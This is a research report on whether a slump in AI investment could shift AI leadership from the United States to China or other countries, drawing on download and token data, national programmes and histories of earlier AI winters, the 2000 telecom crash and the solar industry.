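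Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 language models from November 2023 to March 2026. Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million, or 82% of the Chinese total. Much of Qwen's lead comes from small models, and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three-quarters of all downloads in the study. These models can sort documents or run on a laptop, but they don't compete with Claude or GPT.

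American models do better among large open models than they do in total downloads. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with a target for its size. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached roughly 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell well short of its target. Customers who could no longer afford Claude might therefore move to a free American model. Nvidia would have a reason to keep publishing such models in a slump, because people need chips to run them.

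Traffic on the OpenRouter marketplace is a closer measure of actual use, because it counts the tokens that models process. In the week to 22 November 2026, Chinese models had the most traffic for the 30th week in a row, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026). Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese and processed 111 trillion tokens, while the other three were American and processed 19 trillion. The six Chinese models had 85% of the top nine's traffic but 53% of all traffic, because models outside the top nine processed another 80 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017, a cheap model, handled 31% of all traffic.

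American companies use Chinese models heavily too. In July, Chinese models handled about 58% of the tokens that US companies sent through OpenRouter, three times the share in mid-January, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

But token counts measure computing work more than the number of people served. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) finds that agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, sent 79% of tokens in November. An agent rereads its instructions and earlier results at each step, so its average request in October carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a person's. One programmer running agents all day can use more tokens than an office of people who each ask a chatbot a few questions.

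Open-weight models, most of them Chinese, processed 78% of tokens on OpenRouter in late November, but customers still spent nearly three-quarters of their money on closed models. If both shares apply to the same weeks, customers paid about ten times as much per token for closed models, presumably because they thought the answers were worth it.

OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. It excludes the developers' own services, the big cloud platforms, models that companies run themselves, and apps such as ChatGPT and Doubao. The 210 trillion tokens it handled in that November week were about as many as China had processed in a day and a half in March. Its customers chose a service that makes it easy to change models, so they probably switch more readily than a ministry or a hospital would.

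Chinese AI apps have almost as many users as American ones, but Chinese AI websites get far fewer visits than Western ones. Goujon and colleagues added up the monthly users of the 20 most popular AI apps in June 2026 and found about 1.3 billion for Chinese apps and 1.4 billion for American ones. These totals count a person once for each app they use, and most users of the Chinese apps are in China. Among the top 20 AI websites, Western ones had more than 15 billion visits and Chinese ones about 1 billion. Overall, Chinese companies have a large lead in free models and cheap tokens, but American companies still have most of the revenue.

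### Whose economy gains

Wide use of AI may matter more than having the best model. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, of George Washington University, argues that the country that gains most from a general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use, such as electricity, is the one whose whole economy adapts to it. This differs from the common view that a country rises to great-power status by inventing a new technology and dominating the industry that makes it. General-purpose technologies raise productivity only slowly, as factories, offices and shops reorganise their work around them. That requires a very large number of competent engineers more than a few brilliant inventors.

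In the late 19th century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries and overtook Britain as the leading economy. In the 1980s, Japan did very well in memory chips and consumer electronics but didn't overtake the United States, where businesses of all kinds made better use of computers.

China looked weak by this standard. In a 2023 article on what he called China's "diffusion deficit", Ding sorted the indicators in an international innovation index by whether they measured a country's ability to invent technology or to spread it. China's average rank was about 14th for invention and about 47th for diffusion.

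Newer evidence is mixed. The Chinese government has since made spreading AI a national goal and wants it to reach 70% of the economy by 2027, though Goujon and colleagues call its targets vague. China is also the largest market for industrial robots. But no Chinese company earns more than $1 billion a year selling business software over the internet, while 37 American companies do, with combined revenue of nearly $240 billion. Many offices will get AI through such software, so China may still find it harder to spread AI through offices than through factories. Its chip shortage makes the problem worse, because AI agents need a lot of cloud computing.

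Ding's theory is about a country's own economy, so it gives only limited support to the idea that China would gain power by winning customers abroad. If a Brazilian insurer uses Alibaba's Qwen to handle claims faster, most of the benefit goes to Brazil, and if the insurer runs Qwen on its own computers, Alibaba may get neither money nor data. On this theory, an American slump would help China more if it made American businesses slower to adopt AI than Chinese ones. American businesses could avoid that by using cheap Chinese models themselves.

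### Two loops and eight layers

Luong gives two reasons why wide use might still help Chinese developers make better AI. The first is a digital loop in which a company publishes a model, other developers adapt it and share the results, and the company and its rivals build on the improvements. For example, ByteDance adapted one of Alibaba's Qwen models to caption videos, and the result was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025. Developers have published more than 100,000 adaptations of Qwen models.

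In the second loop, a manufacturer uses a small model to inspect its products, collects data on what the model gets right and wrong, and uses that data to improve the model. Small models don't need the most advanced chips, so US export controls do little to stop this. At one factory in Guangdong, AI that used data from high-definition cameras cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved more than 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year.

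The evidence for the first loop is clearer than for the second. One factory's savings don't show that data from thousands of factories will give a country an advantage, since competing manufacturers may not want to share it. Luong also quotes a founder of Z.ai who wrote in 2025 that China's good data was "fragmented and scattered". The factory loop hardly depends on foreign customers, so it would continue whether or not there was an American slump.

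Kyle Chan's Brookings Institution article *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) argues that limited resources and government policy have pushed Chinese developers to compete in other ways. Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's research site, summarises these as efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. Chan added in written testimony to Congress that Chinese policymakers aren't aiming for AGI. If that is right, a plateau would disappoint the Chinese government less than American investors, who have paid for the chance of much more powerful AI. But Goujon and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Z.ai do want to build AGI, and that Anthropic's Mythos model, which can find and exploit unknown software flaws, has given the Chinese government a new reason to care about the most advanced models.

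Goujon and colleagues also compare the countries across eight layers of technology, from minerals to finished applications. They convert market shares into scores from 0 to 4. "Allies" here means the other G7 countries, the rest of the European Union, and six partners including South Korea and Taiwan.

| Layer | US | Allies | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
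| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Networks | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

China's narrow lead in models reflects how many people download them as well as how good they are. The United States is strongest in cloud computing and applications, and a slump would hit both. China couldn't supply enough chips to take over in cloud computing, but it would have a better chance in applications. AI has made software much cheaper to write, and Goujon and colleagues think companies around the world might use Chinese models to replace the American programs they now rent. China has few software companies of its own to protect from that change.

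China is already the main supplier of many devices, so a factory in Vietnam or Mexico might buy Chinese robots, wireless equipment and AI together. But China would depend on foreign governments letting it sell in their countries. If the United States and its allies banned Chinese equipment from their networks, China could end up able to make far more than it could sell.

### Could a third country gain?

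Countries other than the United States and China start far behind, with only 10% to 18% of the world's AI computing capacity by Epoch AI's estimates from 2025 and 2026. American allies score high on semiconductors in the table above, but close to zero on cloud computing and models. They mostly supply the American AI boom, so they would lose business if it ended.

South Korea has perhaps the best mix of money, engineers and industry. SK Hynix and Samsung make roughly 85% of the world's high-bandwidth memory. In 2025 the government chose five groups, including LG and the internet company Naver, to build competitive Korean models, and three Korean models were trending on Hugging Face in February 2026. Nvidia said in October 2025 that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the government and several large companies. DeepSeek has the equivalent of only 20,000, but the Korean buyers will divide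 their chips, and some will use them to run factories. If American companies halved their orders for AI chips, the Korean memory makers that help pay for these projects would be among the first to suffer.

Japan is exposed to a fall in US investment as both an investor and a supplier. SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, and its subsidiary is building OpenAI's data centre in Ohio. Tokyo Electron sells machines to chip factories. The Japanese government promised in 2024 to support chips and AI with at least 10 trillion yen (about $65 billion) by 2030, so some money would keep coming in a crash. But Japanese models have few users abroad. Japan isn't among the 14 countries in Rhodium's chart of 2025 downloads, which include Belarus and Indonesia.

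The Gulf states have the money to keep investing in AI. Abu Dhabi, which already publishes its own Falcon models, could afford a frontier research programme costing several billion dollars a year. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates and American companies announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus there, equal to about a tenth of all American data centre capacity at the end of that year. But state funds in Abu Dhabi and Qatar have also invested in American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and would lose money in a crash. They might respond by buying more shares in American companies at low prices instead of building a frontier developer at home. The Gulf states would also still need American permission to import the best chips. When Huawei tried to sell its AI chips in the region, the threat of an American backlash put buyers off.

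India's strength is its number of users. Companies have announced nearly 20 gigawatts of AI data centres there since 2025, but much of that depends on foreign money, such as the $15 billion that Google promised for a site in Visakhapatnam. A struggling hyperscaler could easily postpone an Indian project before one at home. The government's own AI programme, approved in 2024, has only about $1.25 billion over five years. As Mahajan argued, India could still gain a lot from using cheap models.

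The European developer Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter model Large 4 in late October 2026, according to The Next Web. The model trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was itself behind the best closed models. European models' share of new adaptations by developers on Hugging Face also fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4% in February 2026, according to Lambert and Brand.

The European Union plans seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion, less than a fifth of what Amazon alone planned to spend in 2026. Xinhua reported in November that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, thought Europe needed at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological independence. A slump might lower the price of Nvidia's chips, so that the gigafactory budget would buy more of them. But the plan also relies on private investors, who might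 be harder to find, and the largest shareholder in the French AI company Mistral is ASML, whose sales depend on chip factories continuing to expand.

These places don't need the best model to win customers. Hugging Face finds that people tend to use models from their own region, which often handle local languages and rules better. A company in Seoul or Bengaluru could download Kimi, adapt it to Korean or Hindi, and sell it to hospitals that had lost their American supplier. The hospitals would probably trust a local company with patients' records more than one in Beijing. This would be a good business, but the company would still have to wait for Moonshot or another developer to release a better model.

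## What did earlier AI winters do to the countries that led?

The United States kept its lead through both AI winters of the twentieth century. Britain, which had some of the world's best AI research in 1970, lost many researchers to other countries after its government cut funding. In the late 1980s, Japan kept funding a large AI project while American AI companies were going out of business, but it didn't catch up.

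### How Britain lost its researchers

In 1963 Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park, started a research group in an Edinburgh flat. Within a few years he had a university department and two eminent colleagues from Cambridge, the psychologist Richard Gregory and the chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins. By 1973 the group's robot, Freddy II, could assemble objects from a heap of parts. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Michie (1990) recalls that one part of the group produced nearly 80 papers, books and theses in five years, and that Britain did "a rather substantial slice" of the world's best AI work. Michie had reason to rate British work highly, since some of it was his own, and he gives no figures for other countries.

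The founders soon fell out. Michie wanted to build intelligent robots, while the other two wanted to use computers to understand the mind. Gregory left for Bristol in 1970. According to Howe's *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007), the group's main sponsor, the Science Research Council, heard about the quarrels and asked for an outside review. Bushell adds in *Brain boxes* (2025) that the council doubted AI research was delivering the promised results, and that Edinburgh and Sussex were both asking for expensive American computers.

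The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, gave the job to James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who worked mainly on fluid flow and had no background in AI. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers. Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, divided the field into three categories:

- A, advanced automation, covered machines that replace people for a specific purpose, such as reading printed text.
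- B, building robots, covered machines that imitate human skills in a small artificial world, such as a table top with coloured blocks.
- C covered computer models of the brain and nervous system.

Lighthill found some respectable progress in A and C, though less than researchers had hoped for, and worse progress in B. Researchers justified B as a bridge between A and C, but Lighthill doubted that it was worth funding. Without B, A would belong to engineering and C to biology, and there would be no separate field of AI to support.

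One of Lighthill's technical objections was the "combinatorial explosion", which makes a problem grow faster than computers can improve. In chess, for example, if each position allows 30 moves, a program has to examine 30 times as many positions to look one move further ahead. A computer a thousand times as fast could look only about two moves further. Lighthill thought this had defeated programs for proving mathematical theorems.

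John McCarthy, one of the American founders of AI, debated Lighthill on television. McCarthy pointed out that scientists had studied turbulence for 100 years without fully understanding it, so slow progress was no reason to abandon a science. According to McCarthy's *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap* (1990), Lighthill replied that it was time to give up on turbulence.

The Freddy project lost its funding in February 1973, two months before the council published the report but after it had circulated in government. In 1974 the university reorganised AI research again and moved Michie into a separate unit. Longuet-Higgins, who had sided with Lighthill, left for Sussex. In its profile of the Edinburgh researcher Alan Bundy, Archives of IT names only four senior members of the department that remained, besides research fellows and students. Howe thinks British academics lost confidence in AI for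 a decade.

Michie says that most of the researchers who lost their jobs found new ones abroad, and that the most gifted were most likely to leave because they were the easiest to hire. Harry Barrow, who had helped build Freddy, went to SRI, a research institute in California. David Warren, who wrote Edinburgh's version of the programming language Prolog, moved to SRI in 1981. Geoffrey Hinton, a student of Longuet-Higgins, had trouble finding funding in Britain and went to San Diego.

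### How far the report was to blame

The Edinburgh group was in trouble before Lighthill's review. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) also finds that the council gave Lighthill guidance beforehand, so the report was less independent than it appeared. Agar traces the report's main criticism to Lighthill's career-long principle that the best research stays close to practical problems. In 1982 Lighthill claimed that the changes after the report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish".

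But in June 1972 the council's own computing committee published a review that singled out machine intelligence for more support. Michie says the council was about to act on the review when Lighthill's report superseded it. If so, British AI might well have grown in the 1970s despite its founders' quarrels. Lighthill's claim about Edinburgh is also hard to accept. Roger Needham, a computer scientist who had largely agreed with the report in 1973, co-wrote a review in 1982 that called for a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

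The report probably did serious damage, because one council paid for so much of the work. Once the council changed its mind, researchers had few other British sponsors to turn to. Gregory had found one in the Medical Research Council, but a robot builder couldn't easily do the same.

Martin Lam, a former British civil servant, later argued that Lighthill's pessimism couldn't have been self-fulfilling because so much AI research continued elsewhere. Michie answered that this was no comfort to Britain. Both points fit McCarthy's view that the report did little harm "except to the British competitive position". The field could survive losing British support because other countries took over the people and ideas.

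### The American cuts of the 1970s

In 1958 the American researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) describes how such predictions helped win generous funding from ARPA, the Pentagon research agency later renamed DARPA. The agency lost patience when the promised machines didn't appear.

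In 1969 Congress had also passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to research with a direct military use. Lighthill's report then prompted the department to set up a panel to examine DARPA's AI programme, and DARPA moved money out of robotics. This hurt SRI, which had specialised in robots. DARPA also ended a speech recognition programme after spending $3 million a year on it for five years, and did not fund the second five years it had planned.

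Accounts of the damage differ. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec, whom Garvey quotes, remembered DARPA cutting contracts worth two million dollars a year "to almost nothing". But the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) finds that funding for the three main centres, at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, hardly fell, although DARPA did ask them for more reports and quicker results. Both accounts could be right, since DARPA could have cut some contracts and still spent nearly as much in total. McCarthy thought the quality of research suffered, and said the later projects of one leading institution "sunk without a trace".

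The history of speech recognition shows what happened to some of the people. James and Janet Baker worked on it at Carnegie Mellon with DARPA's money in the early 1970s, using statistics where most of their colleagues used rules about language. They then went through several employers:

1. In 1975, as the DARPA programme was nearing its end, they joined IBM, which had its own speech research.
2. In 1979 they moved to a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon because they thought IBM was too slow to develop products.
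3. When Exxon left the business, they founded Dragon Systems in 1982.
4. From 1986 they won new contracts from DARPA.
5. In 1997 Dragon released a program that let people dictate to a personal computer in ordinary speech.

The Bakers lost or left one sponsor after another for 20 years but stayed in the United States. A British researcher with the same idea would have found it harder to stay in Britain, and might also have ended up at IBM. The United States therefore kept its main centres through the first winter and gained some of Britain's best researchers.

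### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan made the first open attempt to lead the next stage of AI. Its Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which had guided much of the country's post-war growth, announced the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1981. The project began in 1982 with a plan to spend about $500 million over ten years. It aimed to build computers that could reason, translate and converse, and to make computers easier to use in Japanese.

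Its researchers based the project on logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules. Given the facts that Aiko is Ben's mother and Ben is Chika's father, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, a computer can infer that Aiko is Chika's grandmother. With thousands of facts there are many possible chains of reasoning, which separate processors can follow at the same time. The planners hoped to build a machine that could make between 100 million and a billion such inferences a second. They borrowed ideas from abroad, and Howe says that Warren's Edinburgh version of Prolog strongly influenced them.

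Historians disagree about what the ministry wanted. In *The Next Generation Computer*, Donahue describes the project as an attempt to overtake the American computer industry. Garvey points out that it was the first of Japan's national computing projects to focus on basic research and had no plans for commercial products. The project's design and modest budget support Garvey's reading, though Japan's success in cars and electronics made American suspicion understandable.

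Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor, helped raise alarm about the project in the United States. He praised it in a speech at its launch conference in Tokyo, then toured American computer science departments to warn them about it. In a 1983 book with the writer Pamela McCorduck, he argued that Japan meant to become the world's dominant industrial power and that the United States needed a large AI project for its national defence. By then American researchers found it hard to raise money with promises, and Garvey thinks the Japanese threat worked as well as promises once had.

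Governments and companies responded on a much larger scale than the original project. Thirteen American corporations formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). DARPA began its Strategic Computing programme, Britain began the Alvey Programme, and the European Community began ESPRIT. The budget figures in the table are from Garvey.

| Programme | Country or region | Planned budget | Planned length | Average per year |
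|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Japan | $500 million | 10 years | $50 million |
| Strategic Computing | United States | $1 billion | 10 years | $100 million |
| Alvey | Britain | $500 million | 5 years | $100 million |
| ESPRIT | European Community | $1.5 billion | 5 years | $300 million |

The three government programmes that followed Japan's Fifth Generation project had a combined budget six times as large. They also paid for chips and ordinary software, so the comparison overstates how far Japan's rivals outspent it on AI. But according to the National Research Council, US federal spending on AI research alone rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. It came to just over $1 billion in those five years, about twice the Fifth Generation project's ten-year budget.

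Britain's Alvey programme partly reversed the cuts of the 1970s. Edinburgh's AI department grew from four academic staff to 15, and won overseas clients for its advice on practical uses of AI. But ten years after Lighthill's report, Alvey's officials were still so wary of its criticisms that they avoided the term "artificial intelligence" and funded "intelligent knowledge-based systems" instead. Michie complains that this left out promising areas such as machine learning, which became the basis of nearly all modern AI.

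### The collapse of 1987

The boom of the 1980s depended on expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist. One of the first, MYCIN, helped doctors diagnose blood infections. A programmer would interview an expert, write down their knowledge as hundreds or thousands of if-then rules, and have the computer apply them to each new case.

The method worked for narrow tasks, but a small change in knowledge or practice could make a program useless until someone rewrote its rules by hand. The deeper problem, according to Michie, is that experts often can't explain what they do. A skilled typist can type the alphabet in a few seconds but may need several minutes to write the letters on a diagram of a blank keyboard. A programmer who relied on the typist's description would get a poor set of rules. Michie preferred to have the computer learn the rules from examples of the expert's decisions.

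Many companies ran their expert systems on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for Lisp, the main programming language of American AI. By 1987 ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems could do the same work for less. Customers stopped buying Lisp machines, and most of the companies that made them failed or left the business.

In the mid-1980s, market researchers expected AI sales to reach $4 billion a year by 1990, according to a contribution to *Comments on Martin Lam's article*. Actual sales were a few hundred million dollars at most. Even in the late 1990s, North American companies and agencies spent only about $250 million a year on expert systems, which made up 70% of the commercial AI market.

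Government cuts followed, though they were smaller than the word "winter" suggests. Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who took charge of DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought AI had been oversold. DARPA's spending on basic AI research fell from $44 million in 1987 to $36 million in 1988, but agencies outside the Defense Department raised theirs from $26.5 million to $35 million, so the national total stayed at about $86 million. Between 1991 and 1996, DARPA's wider budget for basic information science, which included AI, fell from $35 million to $22 million a year. DARPA still funded applied work, including about $60 million for a programme on intelligent systems and software in 1995.

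*Strategic Computing* (2002), a history of DARPA's programme by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, concludes that DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computing between 1983 and 1993. It never achieved machine intelligence, the book finds, but it advanced several of the technologies that machine intelligence would have needed. DARPA originally planned to develop chips, parallel computers and AI software together and combine them in a self-driving vehicle, a pilot's assistant and a system for managing naval battles, but it couldn't coordinate so many projects. As AI disappointed, DARPA shifted its attention to fast computers for scientific work such as weather forecasting, a field the United States already led.

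### Why Japan didn't take the lead

Japan's project ran for its full ten years, plus a short extension, and cost about 54 billion yen, or roughly $400 million. Its engineers built several parallel machines, the largest with 512 processors, and wrote logic programs for them. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone, but few companies wanted it.

The main problem was that Japan had invested in much the same technology that was failing in America. Its computers were specialised, like the Lisp machines, and cheap general-purpose processors improved so fast that there was little reason to buy a specialised computer. Its planned programs also relied on people writing down human knowledge as facts and rules. McCarthy thought some of the project's goals for 1992 required new ideas that no amount of money could produce on schedule.

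This is the closest historical parallel to a plateau that affects both the leader and the follower. Continued funding let Japanese researchers take logic programming further, but it didn't help them overtake anyone because the technology led to so little. They would have gained a great deal if logic programming had needed only a few more years of work. To take the lead by spending through a winter, a country also needs to back the right technology.

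The United States also had a large computer industry that didn't depend on AI. Intel, Microsoft and Sun grew quickly while the expert system companies shrank. American researchers could use better and cheaper computers every year, and many found jobs at companies that put AI methods into ordinary products without calling them AI. Microsoft, for example, used AI research to decide when its Office 97 assistant should offer help.

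Patents suggest that Japanese companies nevertheless did a lot of useful AI work. The National Research Council lists the 20 companies with the most AI-related American patents from 1976 to 1997. Sorting them by nationality gives these totals:

| Home country | Companies in the top 20 | AI-related US patents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 12 | 952 |
| Japan | 7 | 611 |
| Netherlands | 1 | 59 |

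Hitachi was second only to IBM. Since companies usually file most of their patents at home, an American count probably understates Japan's share. But the count includes "adaptive systems", a broad term that can cover the controls of a car or a washing machine. The count is a better measure of skill at putting AI into products than of leadership in research. It also doesn't show how many of the Japanese patents came from the Fifth Generation project.

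Japan's challenge may have done the United States more good than harm. In *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race*, Garvey (2020) calls the decade after Japan's 1981 announcement a global arms race. American researchers got far more money from that race than Japanese researchers did, when the US government had been losing interest in AI.

### Canada's patient money

The best evidence that a smaller country can gain from a winter comes from Canada. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, now called CIFAR, began in 1982 with AI and robotics as its first subject. It pays for researchers from different universities to meet and helps free some of their time for long-term questions.

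Hinton moved from Carnegie Mellon to the University of Toronto in 1987 with CIFAR's support, partly because so much American AI funding came from the military. He worked on neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by people. Today's language models are neural networks. In the 1990s and early 2000s, most researchers preferred other methods that needed less computing power and often gave better results. Neural network researchers found it hard to publish their work or raise money.

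In 2004 CIFAR agreed to fund a neural network programme directed by Hinton. It included Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Yann LeCun of New York University. Its budget was tiny compared with that of the Fifth Generation project. The researchers could still do important experiments on ordinary computers, so they mostly needed time, students and each other's ideas.

In 2012, Hinton and two Toronto students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a contest in which programs had five guesses at what each photograph showed. The team's neural network, AlexNet, got all five wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, while the next best entry did so for 26.2%. They had trained AlexNet in about six days on two Nvidia graphics cards made for video games. Within a few years, most AI researchers had switched to neural networks.

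Canada led this branch of the science, but American companies made most of the money from it. Hinton and the two students set up a company with no products and auctioned it to Google for $44 million, and all three joined Google in 2013. LeCun went to Facebook the same year. Sutskever left Google in 2015 to help found OpenAI. Nvidia, whose cards had made the experiment possible, became the main supplier of AI chips. Britain had a similar experience in 2014, when Google bought the London company DeepMind.

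Canada still benefited, as Bengio stayed in Montreal and Hinton kept a post in Toronto. In 2017 the government announced C$125 million for a national AI strategy, which paid for research institutes in three cities. Cohere, which develops language models, is also based in Toronto. But no Canadian AI company has come close to OpenAI's or Anthropic's revenue. CIFAR had paid for the researchers' early work, but Google could offer them far more computing power, data and customers.

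China's Baidu also bid in the auction, but Google could outbid it because Google's advertising business was growing. If American companies had been short of cash in December 2012, the three researchers might have gone to work for a Chinese company. American buyers have often brought foreign discoveries to the United States, and a deep enough slump in the future could stop them just when talented people are looking for work.

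### What would be different now

The earlier winters involved small sums by today's standards. The American government spent $274 million on AI research in 1988, or about $750 million in today's money. Rhodium puts American data centre investment in 2026 at more than a thousand times that. Most of that investment is private, so no single official could do to American AI what the Science Research Council did to Edinburgh.

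AI companies also have paying customers now. Nobody outside the laboratory depended on Freddy in 1973, and the makers of expert systems never reached $4 billion a year in sales. OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue is running at about $105 billion a year, and many of their customers would keep paying in a slump because they use the products in their daily work.

Private money may be less steady in other ways. When DARPA cut its spending on basic AI research in 1988, agencies outside the Pentagon increased theirs, because they had different purposes and budgets. Today's lenders and shareholders watch the same share prices and few companies, so they could all pull back in the same month.

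Research also costs much more now. Hinton's group could keep working through years of neglect because its breakthrough needed only two graphics cards. A small institute could still support people with unusual ideas, and one of them might find a cheaper way to build AI. But if progress continues to depend on huge amounts of compute, a country would need tens of billions of dollars to do what Canada did with a small research programme.

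In the AI winter of the 1980s, sales of office machines and personal computers paid for better chips, whatever happened to AI. Chipmakers now count on AI companies to pay for the next generation, so in another winter even researchers who kept their jobs might no longer get the steady improvement in hardware that made AlexNet possible.

China is also a stronger challenger than Japan was. In the 1980s, Japan had to invent a new kind of computer before it could lead in AI, and until then customers had nothing to switch to. Chinese developers already have models to sell, so they could win users during a slump without a similar scientific breakthrough.

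## Have investment busts in other technologies moved leadership abroad?

Leadership in telecommunications equipment and solar panels moved abroad around the time of an investment bust, though other causes were already contributing in both industries. American internet companies kept their lead through the crash of 2000. The bust in electric cars took place in China, and China's position grew stronger.

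### The crash of 2000

The Nasdaq fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, according to Stock Picker's Corner. The largest North American makers of telephone equipment never recovered from the crash, but the American websites that survived it went on to dominate the internet.

In 1999 the US company Lucent was the world's largest maker of the equipment that telephone companies use to carry calls and data, and Canada's Nortel was second. Lazonick and March report in *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies* that Lucent's revenue fell from $38.3 billion in 1999 to $8.8 billion in 2006, and its staff from 153,000 to 29,800. Lucent then became part of the French company Alcatel, which Nokia later bought, and Nortel went bankrupt.

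*Who Lost Lucent?*, Robert Atkinson's article in American Affairs, traces the boom to a 1996 law that opened local telephone service in the United States to competition. By the end of 1999, more than 2,000 new telephone companies had raised $82 billion, and newcomers accounted for half of Lucent's sales to telephone companies. Lucent lent its customers about $1.5 billion to buy its equipment, and Nortel lent $1.4 billion. When the newcomers failed, both manufacturers lost both the loans and future orders. Nvidia runs the same risk through its guarantee for OpenAI's data centre in Ohio.

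Sales at Ericsson, in Sweden, also fell, by 49% from 2001 to 2003, but the company cut its research and development staff by only 34%. Its chief executive said, "We're going to be the last one to give up." Ericsson could accept the losses because a Swedish bank and the Wallenberg family held most of the votes. Foreigners owned 51.4% of the company in 2000 but had only 1.2% of the votes. Ericsson came out of the bust as the industry's leader, so the lead went to Europe before it went to China.

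Huawei grew in a market that the Chinese government controlled. Imports supplied all of China's telephone equipment in 1982 and none in 2000. Foreign companies that wanted to sell there had to manufacture in joint ventures with Chinese companies and train Chinese engineers, some of whom later worked for Huawei. State banks also financed Huawei's sales. In 1998 one of them, China Construction Bank, provided 3.9 billion yuan in credit for these sales, 45% of all such credit it extended that year. Lucent also sold on credit, but it carried much of the risk itself, while state banks carried Huawei's. By 2020 Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE, had 38% of the world market.

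Atkinson thinks Nortel, and possibly Lucent, would have survived without Huawei. But he argues that the biggest cause of the American decline may have been the government's long campaign to break up AT&T, which had been Lucent's guaranteed customer. Lazonick and March blame Lucent's own strategic mistakes and financial excess at the peak of the boom, which left it without the resources to compete in the recovery. Knowledge at Wharton points to Lucent's slow, bureaucratic culture, and notes that Nortel beat it to a faster generation of optical equipment in 1999. Business Insider quotes the view that the early 1990s to the mid-2000s were "lost time" for the American mobile industry, which supported several technical standards while Europe settled on one.

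The crash probably turned weaknesses that Lucent and Nortel already had into fatal ones. Atkinson rejects bad management as the main explanation for their decline because the same managers had made Nortel the second-largest company in the industry. That isn't convincing, since lending freely to customers can produce rapid growth in a boom and ruin the lender in a bust.

Many American websites failed too. Pets.com spent $300 million in 268 days before declaring bankruptcy, according to Fortune (2025). But Amazon survived, and Google, which had raised $25 million in 1999, was profitable by 2001. A decade after the crash, Google, Amazon and Facebook were the leading internet companies in most of the world. No foreign company had been competitive enough to take their users while American investors were investing less. Alibaba and Baidu later led in China, where the government restricted foreign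 websites, but they won few users elsewhere.

The survivors also had plenty of cheap network capacity. Telephone companies had spent more than $100 billion on fibre-optic cable from 1998 to 2000, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025). Four years after the crash, 85% to 95% of the fibre laid in the 1990s was still unused. ISE Magazine's *The Perils of Irrational Exuberance* says that networks eventually used all of this fibre, but a contributor to *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, an online discussion among network engineers, believes that much of it never carried any traffic because better fibre came on the market. But companies did run the newer fibre through empty pipes left over from the boom.

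AI chips would lose value faster than fibre. If they lose a quarter of their value each year, they would retain only 32% of it after sitting idle for four years. Data centre buildings and their power connections last much longer, as the empty pipes did. American developers could fill the buildings with newer chips after a slump, so even a wasteful boom might leave the United States with an advantage.

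### Solar panels

Solar power is the clearest example of China gaining while Western companies failed, but China did not take the lead from the United States. Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, made the first silicon solar cell in 1954, but Japanese manufacturers led the technology from the 1970s, according to *The Compressed Development of China's Photovoltaic Industry* (Marukawa, 2012). Germany became the largest market in the 2000s. *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (ITIF, 2020) reports that China's share of global solar cell production rose from 14% in 2006 to 60% in 2013.

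American venture capitalists, hoping to lead the next generation of clean energy, invested more than $25 billion in start-ups from 2006 to 2011 and lost over half of it, according to *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan, 2016). Annual funding fell from more than $5 billion in 2008 to $2 billion in 2013. The financial crisis had made it hard to borrow money for factories, fracking had lowered the price of natural gas, and cheap Chinese solar panels were flooding the market.

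Gaddy and colleagues nevertheless think that most of the start-ups failed for other reasons. Companies developing new materials, chemicals or processes returned only a sixth of their early investors' money, while clean energy software companies returned about three and a half times what investors put in. A new kind of solar cell could take hundreds of millions of dollars and many years to develop, and would then have to compete with ordinary panels on price. Large energy companies seldom bought struggling start-ups, as drug companies often do. AI developers write software, but their costs now look more like those of a solar factory. They have an advantage over the solar start-ups, though, because rich hyperscalers might buy them.

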